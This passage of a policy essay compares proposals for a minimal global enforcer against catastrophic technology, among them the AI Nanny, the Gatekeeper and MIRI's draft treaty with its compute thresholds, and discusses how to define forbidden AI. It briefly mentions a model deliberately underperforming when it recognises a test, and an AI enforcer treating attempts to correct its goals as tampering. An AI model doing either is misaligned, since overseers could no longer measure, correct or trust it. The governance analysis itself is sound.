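The welfare goals also determine how much the Nanny would forbid, because Goertzel has it stop whatever threatens its other goals and names no banned weapon or machine. An engineered plague would be forbidden mainly because the Nanny is supposed to abolish disease and involuntary death. The same rule could cover any technology that might seriously disrupt the supply of food or medicine. A minimal version of the Nanny would need an explicit list of dangers, because without the welfare goals the rule would protect little more than the Nanny's own position and the eventual handover.

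People would have little control over the Nanny. They could not use the majority rule to dismiss it, because the rule lets them block actions but not order them. The Nanny would also have to predict what people would think of things it had not told them about. Goertzel's only reply was "Oops" when he considered the possibility that someone might find a fatal flaw soon after launch, with no way to undo the mistake.

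The terms of the handover are also unclear. The stated goal is a handover "within 200 years", which would allow an early exit, but Goertzel accepted that if people solved the harder problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had not solved it after 200 years, he suggested launching the Nanny again. Control would pass to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, and someone would have to develop that AI while the Nanny was suppressing technologies that threatened the Nanny itself.

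Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI (cited in Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*). Goertzel has a reasonable answer to part of this, since the Nanny mostly avoids the problem of keeping goals stable through radical self-modification. But its designers would still have to specify the right goals for something much cleverer than themselves, and Goertzel admitted that this had no perfect solution. He was less worried that the Nanny would seek power for itself, because it would have no equal rivals.

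### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a much narrower enforcer. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Under this AI, people could have plenty of robot helpers with slightly less than human intelligence, and could merge with machines, but technological progress would be "forever stymied".

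The Gatekeeper has the shortest mandate of these designs. It enforces a single prohibition, and its goal includes keeping interference low. It would not intervene in a war or a plague unless the event threatened the prohibition.

How much the Gatekeeper would interfere depends on what counts as necessary. If it could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rival, it might only need to watch the largest data centres. If it had to get the risk as close to zero as possible, it might watch every computer and every programmer, and that could still count as interfering as little as necessary. A designer would have to state how much risk it should tolerate, which a short description of its goal leaves out.

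The Gatekeeper has no end date and would be very hard to replace. People who came to regret it would probably need another superintelligence to overcome it, and its one prohibition would prevent them from creating one.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, so people enforce much the same prohibition using much more oppressive methods. His "Protector God" has an enormous mandate because it tries to maximise human happiness, though its interventions are subtle and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

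### Turchin and colleagues' classification

Most work on AI safety concerns how to make one particular system safe. Turchin and colleagues call these local solutions, because they do nothing about a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. Global solutions cover every AI on Earth, and the three authors sort them into four groups:

- No AI: a ban or some other obstacle keeps anyone from building advanced AI.
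- One AI: the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- Many AIs: a network of AIs acts as a police force against any that goes rogue.
- Humans inside AI: people enhance themselves or become part of the AI systems.

A minimal enforcer could belong to any of the first three groups. The Sysop, the Nanny and the Gatekeeper are versions of "one AI", while an authority like Baruch's, but for AI instead of atomic energy, would come under "no AI". Turchin and colleagues think a UN agency with this job would need the power to use force, possibly including cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons. They call it functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI. That description seems right for the agency's capacity, but its mandate could still be very short.

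They also describe four levels of AI Nanny. The first and simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI that an international project might build, relying on vast stores of data rather than quick reasoning. At this level they also consider an "AI king", a human mind copied onto fast hardware to govern the world, which they concede would be controversial. The third is a police force of many narrow AIs, and the fourth is Goertzel's Nanny.

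The simplest level is much closer to a minimal singleton than Goertzel's design. It has one prohibition and no welfare goals, and it is probably too limited to outwit the people in charge of it. But a surveillance system cannot close a laboratory in a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments would have to supply the force, which would make them a large part of the enforcer. Turchin and colleagues hope for a system strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

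None of the AI designs explains well how the enforcer would gain power. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an AI built in the United States stopped a Chinese project, that could count as an act of war. Even announcing a plan to build such an AI might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A peaceful route would probably need a world government first, which they consider unlikely unless a spectacular AI disaster persuaded countries to give up sovereignty. The AI designs therefore do not avoid the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, unless the AI can take over before anyone can respond.

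### The designs compared

| Design | What it forbids | Powers | Who can change it | When it ends | Really minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Unauthorised bombs, bomb material and dangerous atomic work; interference with the Authority | Runs dangerous plants, licenses and inspects the rest; no army of its own | States, by treaty; unclear who redraws the line around dangerous work | No end date | Nearly, but it also promotes atomic energy |
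| Sysop | Attacks on others; creating and abusing sentient beings | Control of all matter in the Solar System | The AI itself | No end date | No: it also divides up property |
| AI Nanny | Any technology that threatens its goals | Worldwide surveillance, robots and infrastructure | Nobody directly; majorities can block actions | Within 200 years, with a possible relaunch | No: it also works to abolish disease and scarcity |
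| Gatekeeper | A second superintelligence | Whatever prevention requires | Probably nobody | Never | Yes in mandate; its conduct depends on how much risk it tolerates |
| Surveillance-only Nanny | Self-improving AI | Monitoring; others supply the force | Whoever runs it | Unspecified | Yes in mandate, but it is not a singleton by itself |

### What the authors thought later

Tegmark presented the Gatekeeper as one of twelve possible futures, without recommending it. In February 2026 he called on lawmakers to write popular red lines on AI into law, which would take ordinary legislation, not a superintelligence.

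In the 2011 essay, Goertzel called the Nanny "odious" and said the idea irritated him, but he felt the same way about government and considered both necessary. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the leap to vastly superhuman AI "eternally" as well as one that would only delay it. The permanent version conflicts with his own fifth premise and removes the time limit that made the Nanny easiest to accept.

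Of those who proposed minimal enforcers, Yudkowsky changed his mind the most. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) argued that programmers should not give an AI a fixed list of moral rules, because it would disregard everything they had left out. It might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down any ten rights, he would get "at least three Wrong". He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree. He still hoped that the result would be a small set of background rules that people could learn, and that it would be a temporary breathing space for humanity to grow up in. He had once believed that the rules should exclude every nonconsensual effect of one person on another, but he was no longer sure.

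In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it. He added that he was not allowed to program this preference into an AI, because it was only his own. Hanson replied that many people would still see the attempt as an act of war against them, however fair the method. That objection applies to minimal enforcers too, because keeping the list of prohibitions short does not mean that anyone agreed to it.

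On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes the Sysop proposal, as the work of a different person with the same name. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard him present the Sysop in about 2001, contrasts that talk with his recent call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. MIRI, the institute where he works, drafted an international agreement for such a ban in 2025. Governments would do the enforcing, as Baruch had wanted.

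## Which prohibitions the mandate would need

A list of prohibitions is more likely to stay short if it starts with one rule and somebody has to justify every addition. The natural first rule is a ban on unsafe superintelligence, the only prohibition that Tegmark's Gatekeeper enforces. Another rule belongs on the list only if somebody could obey the existing ones and still destroy civilisation or overthrow the enforcer. Bostrom's threshold for destruction is adequate here: the death of 15% of the world's population or a comparable economic collapse. Even a rule that passes this test may be the wrong remedy if defences would work as well or if it would stop too much harmless activity.

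Even the AI rule alone would have significant drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

The form of the AI rule also affects how soon the list needs other rules. If the enforcer permits superintelligence that has passed safety tests, or is itself a superintelligence, research could become much faster, and new weapons would then arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

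### Engineered pathogens

Someone could obey the AI rule and still release an engineered plague. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth unless governments had prepared very thoroughly, for example by stockpiling hazmat suits.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews who might be able to do this. AI mainly gives lone actors information, and they still struggle with the laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks similar to steps in building a virus. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what novices can do today. On computer-based tasks, another study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the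 internet. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States could already do a lot without AI. Nobody has published a demonstration of a new AI-designed human pathogen working in the laboratory, but researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

Defences such as far-UVC lamps, which can disinfect indoor air, could replace part of a prohibition. But attack may be much cheaper than defence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that a new virus might cost about $100,000 to develop and a vaccine against it over $1 billion. That comparison somewhat understates the case for defence, because a vaccine typically works against one virus while lamps and masks work against many. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage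 in biology and that AI may increase it. A rule therefore seems necessary, at least until such defences are widespread.

A ban on designing genomes would do too much harm, because researchers use the same tools to develop vaccines and antimicrobial drugs. Chan and colleagues want risk evaluations to focus on the capabilities most closely tied to large-scale harm. A pathogen that could cause such harm would probably need several traits at once, such as transmissibility, immune evasion and resistance to treatment. A prohibition could likewise cover only making organisms that combine these traits, leaving most biological research unrestricted. The enforcer could concentrate on DNA synthesis, the step at which a sequence on a computer becomes a physical molecule. However, existing screening often checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design sequences that have the same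 function but look different.

A ban on mirror life would require giving up much less. Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and scientists worry that immune systems would not detect them. A ban on whole organisms would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs.

### Nuclear weapons

A rule on nuclear weapons would apply to far fewer people than a rule on pathogens, because only nine states have them, but it less clearly passes the threshold of harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's arsenals probably could not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Such a winter would be much more likely if a larger industrial base let states build a thousand times as many warheads. A cap on warheads would deal with that danger. But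 a state with even a few dozen warheads could threaten the enforcer's cities or data centres, and this seems a stronger reason for a complete ban than the risk of nuclear winter.

Missile defence is a poor substitute for a prohibition. A state with an effective shield could strike first without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready.

Bostrom describes two versions of the ban. In one, every state dismantles its weapons and accepts inspections intrusive enough to stop anyone from rebuilding them. In the other, the global authority keeps its own arsenal as a buffer against cheating. This makes cheating less tempting but leaves the authority with weapons nobody else can match.

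Banning nuclear weapons would restrict lawful activity fairly little. Nuclear power could continue under inspection, although Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper electricity is not worth making bombs much easier to build. States would give up much more in security. Baruch acknowledged in a 1946 speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive, that a country would not give up a winning weapon without a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps "against war itself".

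### Conquest, coups and drone swarms

A ban on nuclear weapons would probably require a ban on conquest too. If the enforcer takes away a small country's nuclear deterrent and then lets a larger neighbour invade, other countries will have a strong reason to hide their warheads.

Drone swarms are a separate reason to limit armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar (their dimensions actually come to slightly more), so a state or company with advanced factories might build them quickly and in secret. Drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. They also have many civilian uses, so the rule would have to forbid arming them in large numbers, but a factory could switch from harmless to armed drones at a late stage.

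A general rule against seizing power by force is harder to justify. Insiders or hackers could take over an automated army, or the company that built it could leave itself a backdoor. Such a coup would be terrible for the country, but in most countries it would not devastate civilisation or threaten the enforcer. The rule would also force the enforcer to decide which governments are lawful, and it would protect dictators from revolutions. A limit on the size of automated armies would cover the coups that endanger the whole world, and states could inspect their own military AI for backdoors.

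### Self-replicating machines

Machines that copy themselves could become dangerous even if the first one was tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. If one gram of machines doubled every week for a year, it would grow to 2⁵² grams, or about 4.5 billion tonnes. Real machines would eventually run short of materials or energy, but an enforcer that noticed them after six months would have 67 tonnes to destroy, possibly scattered over a continent.

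Nobody can build self-replicating machines yet. Leading laboratories or states would probably build them first, but others could copy a working design. Defence might require building more self-replicating machines to hunt the first ones, which is what the prohibition is meant to prevent.

How much benefit a ban would sacrifice depends almost entirely on its wording. Robot factories that build more robot factories could make people enormously richer, and a ban on all self-replication would forbid them. A narrower rule would forbid only machines that can copy themselves in the open from materials they find there. Factories that depend on delivered parts would remain legal, because the enforcer could stop them by cutting off the supply. The narrower rule would sacrifice very little now, so there is a good case for including it even though the danger is speculative.

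### Space resources

A company that put solar panels around the Sun might become too powerful to control, even though it would not kill anyone. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and using it with 10% efficiency would supply more than a billion times the energy that humanity uses today. They worry that someone could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance, as countries have done by seizing land.

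At first only a few states and companies could attempt this. Defence would not help much once one of them had a billion times everyone else's energy, so the enforcer would have to act early. Hanson's race to the stars is another reason for an early rule.

A rule on space could forbid any one party from controlling enough energy or material to challenge the enforcer, and forbid launching self-replicating probes without general agreement. It would not need to stop satellites or asteroid mining. Someone would still have to decide who gets the rest of the Solar System, but a minimal enforcer could prevent large claims until a separate treaty settled that.

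### Physics experiments

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead given a 1% chance of disaster, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A single authority could remove that pressure by prohibiting everyone from testing until the question was settled.

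Without a race, the case for a rule is weak. Only a few large laboratories can run experiments of this kind today, and Bostrom accepts that, according to analysis, those considered so far have a negligible chance of causing disaster. No defence could work if the planet were destroyed, but the expected number of deaths does not clearly justify a ban. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The chance that the physicists have made a mistake is probably higher than either of those probabilities, so their calculation cannot settle whether a ban is justified.

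No known experiment makes it necessary to require independent review before researchers create conditions that have never occurred in nature. Such a rule would delay some research but forbid very little, and it would be a sensible addition if a specific experiment gave physicists reason to worry.

### When many small acts add up

The rules so far forbid acts that are dangerous in themselves, but in Type-2b vulnerabilities, a great many slightly harmful acts add up to a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of waste heat from nuclear fusion. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, even without any greenhouse gases.

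Humanity now produces about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. Reaching 50% would take a 5,000-fold increase, or a little over 12 doublings. If automated industry doubled its energy use every two years, it would reach that level in about 25 years.

No single fusion plant would be dangerous, and banning them all would be absurd. The world would instead need to cap total heat and share out the allowance, either by taxing each unit of heat or by issuing a limited number of permits. Appeals to conscience would probably not be enough. Bostrom notes that persuading people to give up 2% of their income for the common good instead of 1% would prevent disaster only where the harmful act was worth between 1% and 2% of their income.

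Taxes and permits would be hard to fit within a mandate limited to prohibitions. An enforcer that sets them decides how much each person may do, and it may also collect a great deal of money. Any singleton is able to tax by Bostrom's definition, but a minimal one is not supposed to have the authority to do so.

One solution is for the enforcer to forbid each state to exceed a national limit and let the state choose between taxes, permits and bans. This keeps the enforcer from having to deal with individuals' taxes, but somebody still has to set the limits. Equal shares per person would favour India over the United States, while shares based on present use would favour the United States. If the enforcer makes that choice, it is distributing wealth, even if the rule is written as a prohibition. A treaty among states could set the limits and leave the enforcer to police them, but states might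 not agree in time.

### The supporting rules

Any list of prohibitions would need at least three supporting rules to last: nobody may become a rival to the enforcer, tamper with it or evade its inspections. These supporting rules would apply much more broadly than the primary ones.

A ban on rivals covers anything that could let someone resist the enforcer. That includes large conventional armies and perhaps a military alliance of several states. It could also include purely defensive technology. A country with a perfect missile shield and secure underground factories would threaten nobody, but it could build whatever it liked behind them. The enforcer would therefore have reason to forbid some of the defences that might otherwise make prohibitions unnecessary.

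The ban on evading inspections applies even to people who have never considered building a weapon. In Baruch's plan, the Authority would have licensed research reactors and the production of radioactive tracers used in medicine. Its staff would also have had free access to prospect for uranium and thorium. AI could require even broader inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the infrastructure for dangerous AI has many other uses and that it may be hard to tell dangerous work from harmless work. A company that used its data centre only to forecast the weather would still break the rule if it turned inspectors away.

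A ban on tampering covers hacking the enforcer's sensors or bribing its staff. But Baruch proposed to punish any "willful interference" with the Authority's activities, a phrase that might also cover a strike by workers at one of its plants or a government's delay in issuing visas. An AI enforcer might treat an attempt to correct its goals as tampering. Founders would have to write exceptions for criticism, lawsuits and authorised changes to the enforcer.

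Because of the supporting rules, the number of prohibitions is also a poor measure of the enforcer's power. Even if the founders deleted the rules on armies and space resources, a broad ban on rivals would still cover most of the same conduct.

### Closed and open lists

A closed list names everything it forbids, so it misses technologies that nobody has invented yet. An open list adds a clause such as "anything comparably dangerous". That covers new technologies, but if the enforcer decides what is comparable, it can expand its own mandate.

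Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, traces this decades-long dispute among diplomats to a 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction. The definition included atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "comparable" destructive effect. A UN commission on conventional weapons used the definition only to mark the limits of its own work, so the clause on future weapons did not ban anything.

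In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning all new weapons of mass destruction, with the specific weapons to be settled in later negotiations. It suggested including infrasound weapons that damage internal organs and genetic weapons that affect heredity. Western states wanted a separate treaty for each new weapon as it appeared, with a definite scope and adequate verification. In 1977 the Soviet Union added a list of radiological, particle-beam, infrasonic and electromagnetic weapons. Nothing on the list resembles unsafe AI, which suggests that even a closed list written by a superpower might become badly outdated.

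A 1978 compromise called for efforts to prohibit new types of weapon, allowed specific agreements on any that states identified, and kept the question under review. It did not settle the argument, and in 2020 Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted in a United Nations committee against a resolution on new weapons of mass destruction.

The Western approach was also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty on radiological weapons in 1979. Other states wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations too, and Zaleski reports that there had been no substantive progress ten years later. If a new pathogen leaves only days to respond, negotiating a separate treaty for each danger will be too slow.

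One compromise is to let an outside body add prohibitions, so that the enforcer cannot expand its own list. In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed something similar, a group of government experts who would study possible new weapons but could not ban them. The difficulty is that the outside body would need expertise, which Baruch wanted to concentrate in the Authority itself. If it relied on the enforcer for information, it would probably approve most of what the enforcer asked for, so it would need its own scientists and the right to inspect the enforcer's evidence.

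An outside body might also be too slow in an emergency. The enforcer could be allowed to impose a temporary ban that lapses after, say, 60 days unless the outside body confirms it. This seems the best way to deal with sudden discoveries, but the enforcer must not be able to impose the same ban again once it lapses. Some dangers, such as a published recipe for a plague, will outlast any temporary ban, so the outside body would have to decide within the 60 days.

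A numerical threshold could limit what either of them may add. Bostrom's figure, the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, is very demanding. The Second World War killed about 3%. But a threshold of harm also needs a threshold of probability, because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Estimates of that probability may be very rough. For a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom suggests that death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive may be about equally likely. Only the last exceeds 15%, so a single attack would have about a one-in-five chance of passing the threshold. That would be enough to allow a ban if the rule required a 10% chance, but not if it required 50%.

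A threshold also does not limit the ban on rivals, which is open-ended even if the list of prohibitions is fixed. If the enforcer decides who counts as a rival, it can forbid a new technology without showing that the technology could kill anyone. The founders would have to give that decision to the outside body too.

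## Defining forbidden AI in terms that last

A ban on unsafe superintelligence has to define what it forbids clearly enough that an inspector in a data centre knows what to look for. Its drafters can define a forbidden system by what goes into it (mainly chips and computing power), what it can do, how it works, or what it is for. Any of these definitions will let some dangerous systems through and forbid some harmless ones. The definition also has to last for decades, although AI methods change within months.

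### Limits on training and chips

The most detailed definition by inputs is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and set three limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold).
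- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. This limit is mainly for models older than the treaty.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no approval.

A limit on chips supports these thresholds. Any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia model, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days under good conditions to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. People with unmonitored chips could therefore reach the lower threshold, but it would be impractical for them to reach the forbidden level.

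Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, and computation is fairly easy to define and measure.

The Strict Threshold is low enough to forbid training runs that people already do. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal. A large medical model might also exceed the limit, though the treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considers safe.

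The limits would also allow some dangerous things. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the Strict Threshold. Many are free to download, so the treaty does not try to stop people from using them. Some models also do much better on hard problems when they can use more computation to solve them, and a limit on training does not count this computation.

Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The treaty defines a training run as the process that adjusts a model's own parameters, which seems to exclude the compute used to train the large model. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes a stricter count that includes every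 computation that could have affected an AI's output, including the training of any model that supplied its data.

### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, they will double 30 times in 20 years, and a given capability would then need about a billion (2³⁰) times less compute.

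Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses three but mentions a newer estimate of about six. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5, though he gives most weight to the compute needed to run models rather than train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about ten from individual models, with a range from two to 400, but its authors consider the method quite unreliable.

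The best single figure for training is probably Epoch AI's guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. It is recent and tries to include post-training, which most older estimates largely leave out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure than MIRI's own draft treaty. It looks at how little compute later models needed to match a capability that an earlier model had already reached. An enforcer needs to know something close to this, since it has to stop latecomers as well as leaders.

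| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1% of the compute is enough | Fall after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 5 years | About 100 million times |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years | About 1 billion times |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years | About 3.5 billion times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 years | 10²⁰ times |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60 times | 1.1 years | More than 10³⁵ times |

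The faster rates cannot last 20 years. If the compute needed fell tenfold every year, an AI that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10,000 operations in 2046, too few to adjust each parameter of a large model even once. The time it takes for the compute needed to fall to 1% is more informative, because the Monitored Threshold is 1% of the Strict Threshold. If Epoch AI is right, an AI that needs a forbidden training run when states sign the treaty would need only a week on 16 unmonitored chips two years later. No state has signed it, and at the same rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP already achieves roughly what took 10²⁵ when the draft came out.

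The enforcer could lower its limits, but then it would have to watch many more people. To keep up with even a threefold yearly improvement, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two after two years and below one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. An enforcer with a mandate to keep the risk constant can therefore go from monitoring a few data centres to monitoring every home without anyone adding a prohibition.

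Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that continued for another 20 years, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $150. Unless the limits were revised, a chip limit would then forbid an ordinary home computer and a training limit would allow almost anything.

### Banning the research that weakens the limits

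To slow this decay, the draft treaty also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites to avoid monitoring, AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. The treaty's technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which researchers must report, and a banned one, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

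Such a ban might work better than past trends suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. In small runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the innovations it tested had a combined efficiency gain of only about eight times over an older design, the LSTM. An earlier estimate put the whole field's gain over a decade at 22,000 times. If much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale, a cap on scale would stop some of it even without a research ban. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow runs big enough to get the large gains.

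The same research found that the move from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. An enforcer could suppress hundreds of minor improvements and still fail because it missed one major one. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data. If so, the enforcer would have to supervise people who don't think of themselves as AI researchers.

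Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. In Tadepalli's simulations, with compute and the number of human researchers fixed, AI progress begins to accelerate in a self-sustaining way 49% of the time. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a cap on chips would keep progress steady.

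The research ban is much vaguer than the thresholds it protects. It applies to methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute required, and someone has to decide what those words mean in each case. A team that finds a way to train a medical model with less compute may not know whether the method would also work for general-purpose AI until it has tried.

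### Limits on what an AI can do

A definition by capability would avoid this decay, because it applies however little compute a system needs. The treaty uses such a definition for superintelligence, which it describes as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition will be as good in 50 years as it is now, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. In practice an enforcer would need an easier test, and every such test has its own problems.

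Many tests quickly become too easy for AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human experts average 70%. Aguirre reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, and that the later models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88% respectively. If a treaty in mid-2024 had banned any AI that beat the experts, it would have outlawed o1 within months, and few people would now consider o1 a threat to civilisation. Epoch AI notes that models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to measure long-term trends, and that developers can train models to do well on them without making the models equally good at real work.

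The evaluator METR's time horizon measure should last longer. It is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's 2026 figures, which Tadepalli uses, the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. A treaty could forbid any AI with a horizon above, say, one month. But it would have to specify the success rate used to measure the horizon, since the same model has a shorter horizon if it must succeed 80% of the time. METR's tasks are also all in software and research, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could manipulate people might fall below the limit.

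It would be more relevant to forbid AI that can automate AI research, but that ability is even harder to measure. Tadepalli points out that nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic staff have sorted the company's model research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but they published only overall shares. An outside enforcer would therefore depend on data the developer controls.

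A test also measures only how a model performed on that occasion, which may be below its best. Scher and colleagues worry that someone might find a new way of prompting an old AI that makes it perform much better. The amount of computation used in the test also matters. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of one set of visual puzzles, so an inspector who used a thousandth of that might have seen much weaker performance. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly, and its developer might have little reason to check for this if a high score meant losing the model.

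For these reasons, a high score is much better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. Testing also can't prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI, because the AI has to be trained before it can be tested. The draft treaty reasonably uses tests to check whether the compute limits are still low enough.

### Limits on how an AI works

Aguirre defines forbidden AI partly by its properties. He reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence, a system that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means it can carry out long or complex tasks without much supervision, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. Strong generality means it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at what it does best.

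All three properties have to be present. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would leave most such systems to lighter regulation. A developer would need a government to approve a safety plan before training a system with all three, and would need strong evidence of safety before releasing it.

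This definition should last longer than a FLOP count because it doesn't depend on any particular hardware or algorithm. But it doesn't cover some very dangerous narrow systems. Aguirre accepts that an AI expert in virology should face stricter rules even if it can do nothing else and never acts by itself. A system can also become forbidden after its developer has finished with it, because, as Aguirre notes, people can turn language models into agents by adding ordinary software around them. He counts GPT-4 as strongly general and o3 as strongly intelligent. Many of today's AI agents probably have all three properties already, so an outright ban on the combination would forbid products that millions of people use.

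Aguirre therefore adds two caps that do not depend on anyone's judgement of a system. No AI could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until states agreed to lift the caps. The training cap is 1,000 times higher than the Strict Threshold, a gap equal to three years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Aguirre set it above the training compute of any AI that existed in March 2025 because he wanted to prevent a runaway to superintelligence without stopping all further development.

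The speed cap also gets weaker with time. By Aguirre's rough estimate, o3 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve its puzzles as fast as a person. If running an AI becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same cap would allow about 100 times human speed after five years, which is the speed Aguirre uses to illustrate superintelligence. He expects a future agency might have to lower the caps, and admits that with fast enough progress a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

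Under another design rule in the draft treaty, anyone training above the Monitored Threshold may use only training techniques on an approved list. New techniques are illegal until someone approves them, so an out-of-date list forbids too much instead of too little. This is safer than an out-of-date FLOP limit, but it gives whoever keeps the list a great deal of control over research.

### Limits on what an AI is for

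Some weapons treaties define what they forbid by its purpose. For example, a protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not lasers that blind people by accident. Scher and colleagues discuss the protocol as a precedent, but consider this kind of definition too weak for superintelligence, which a developer might create without meaning to.

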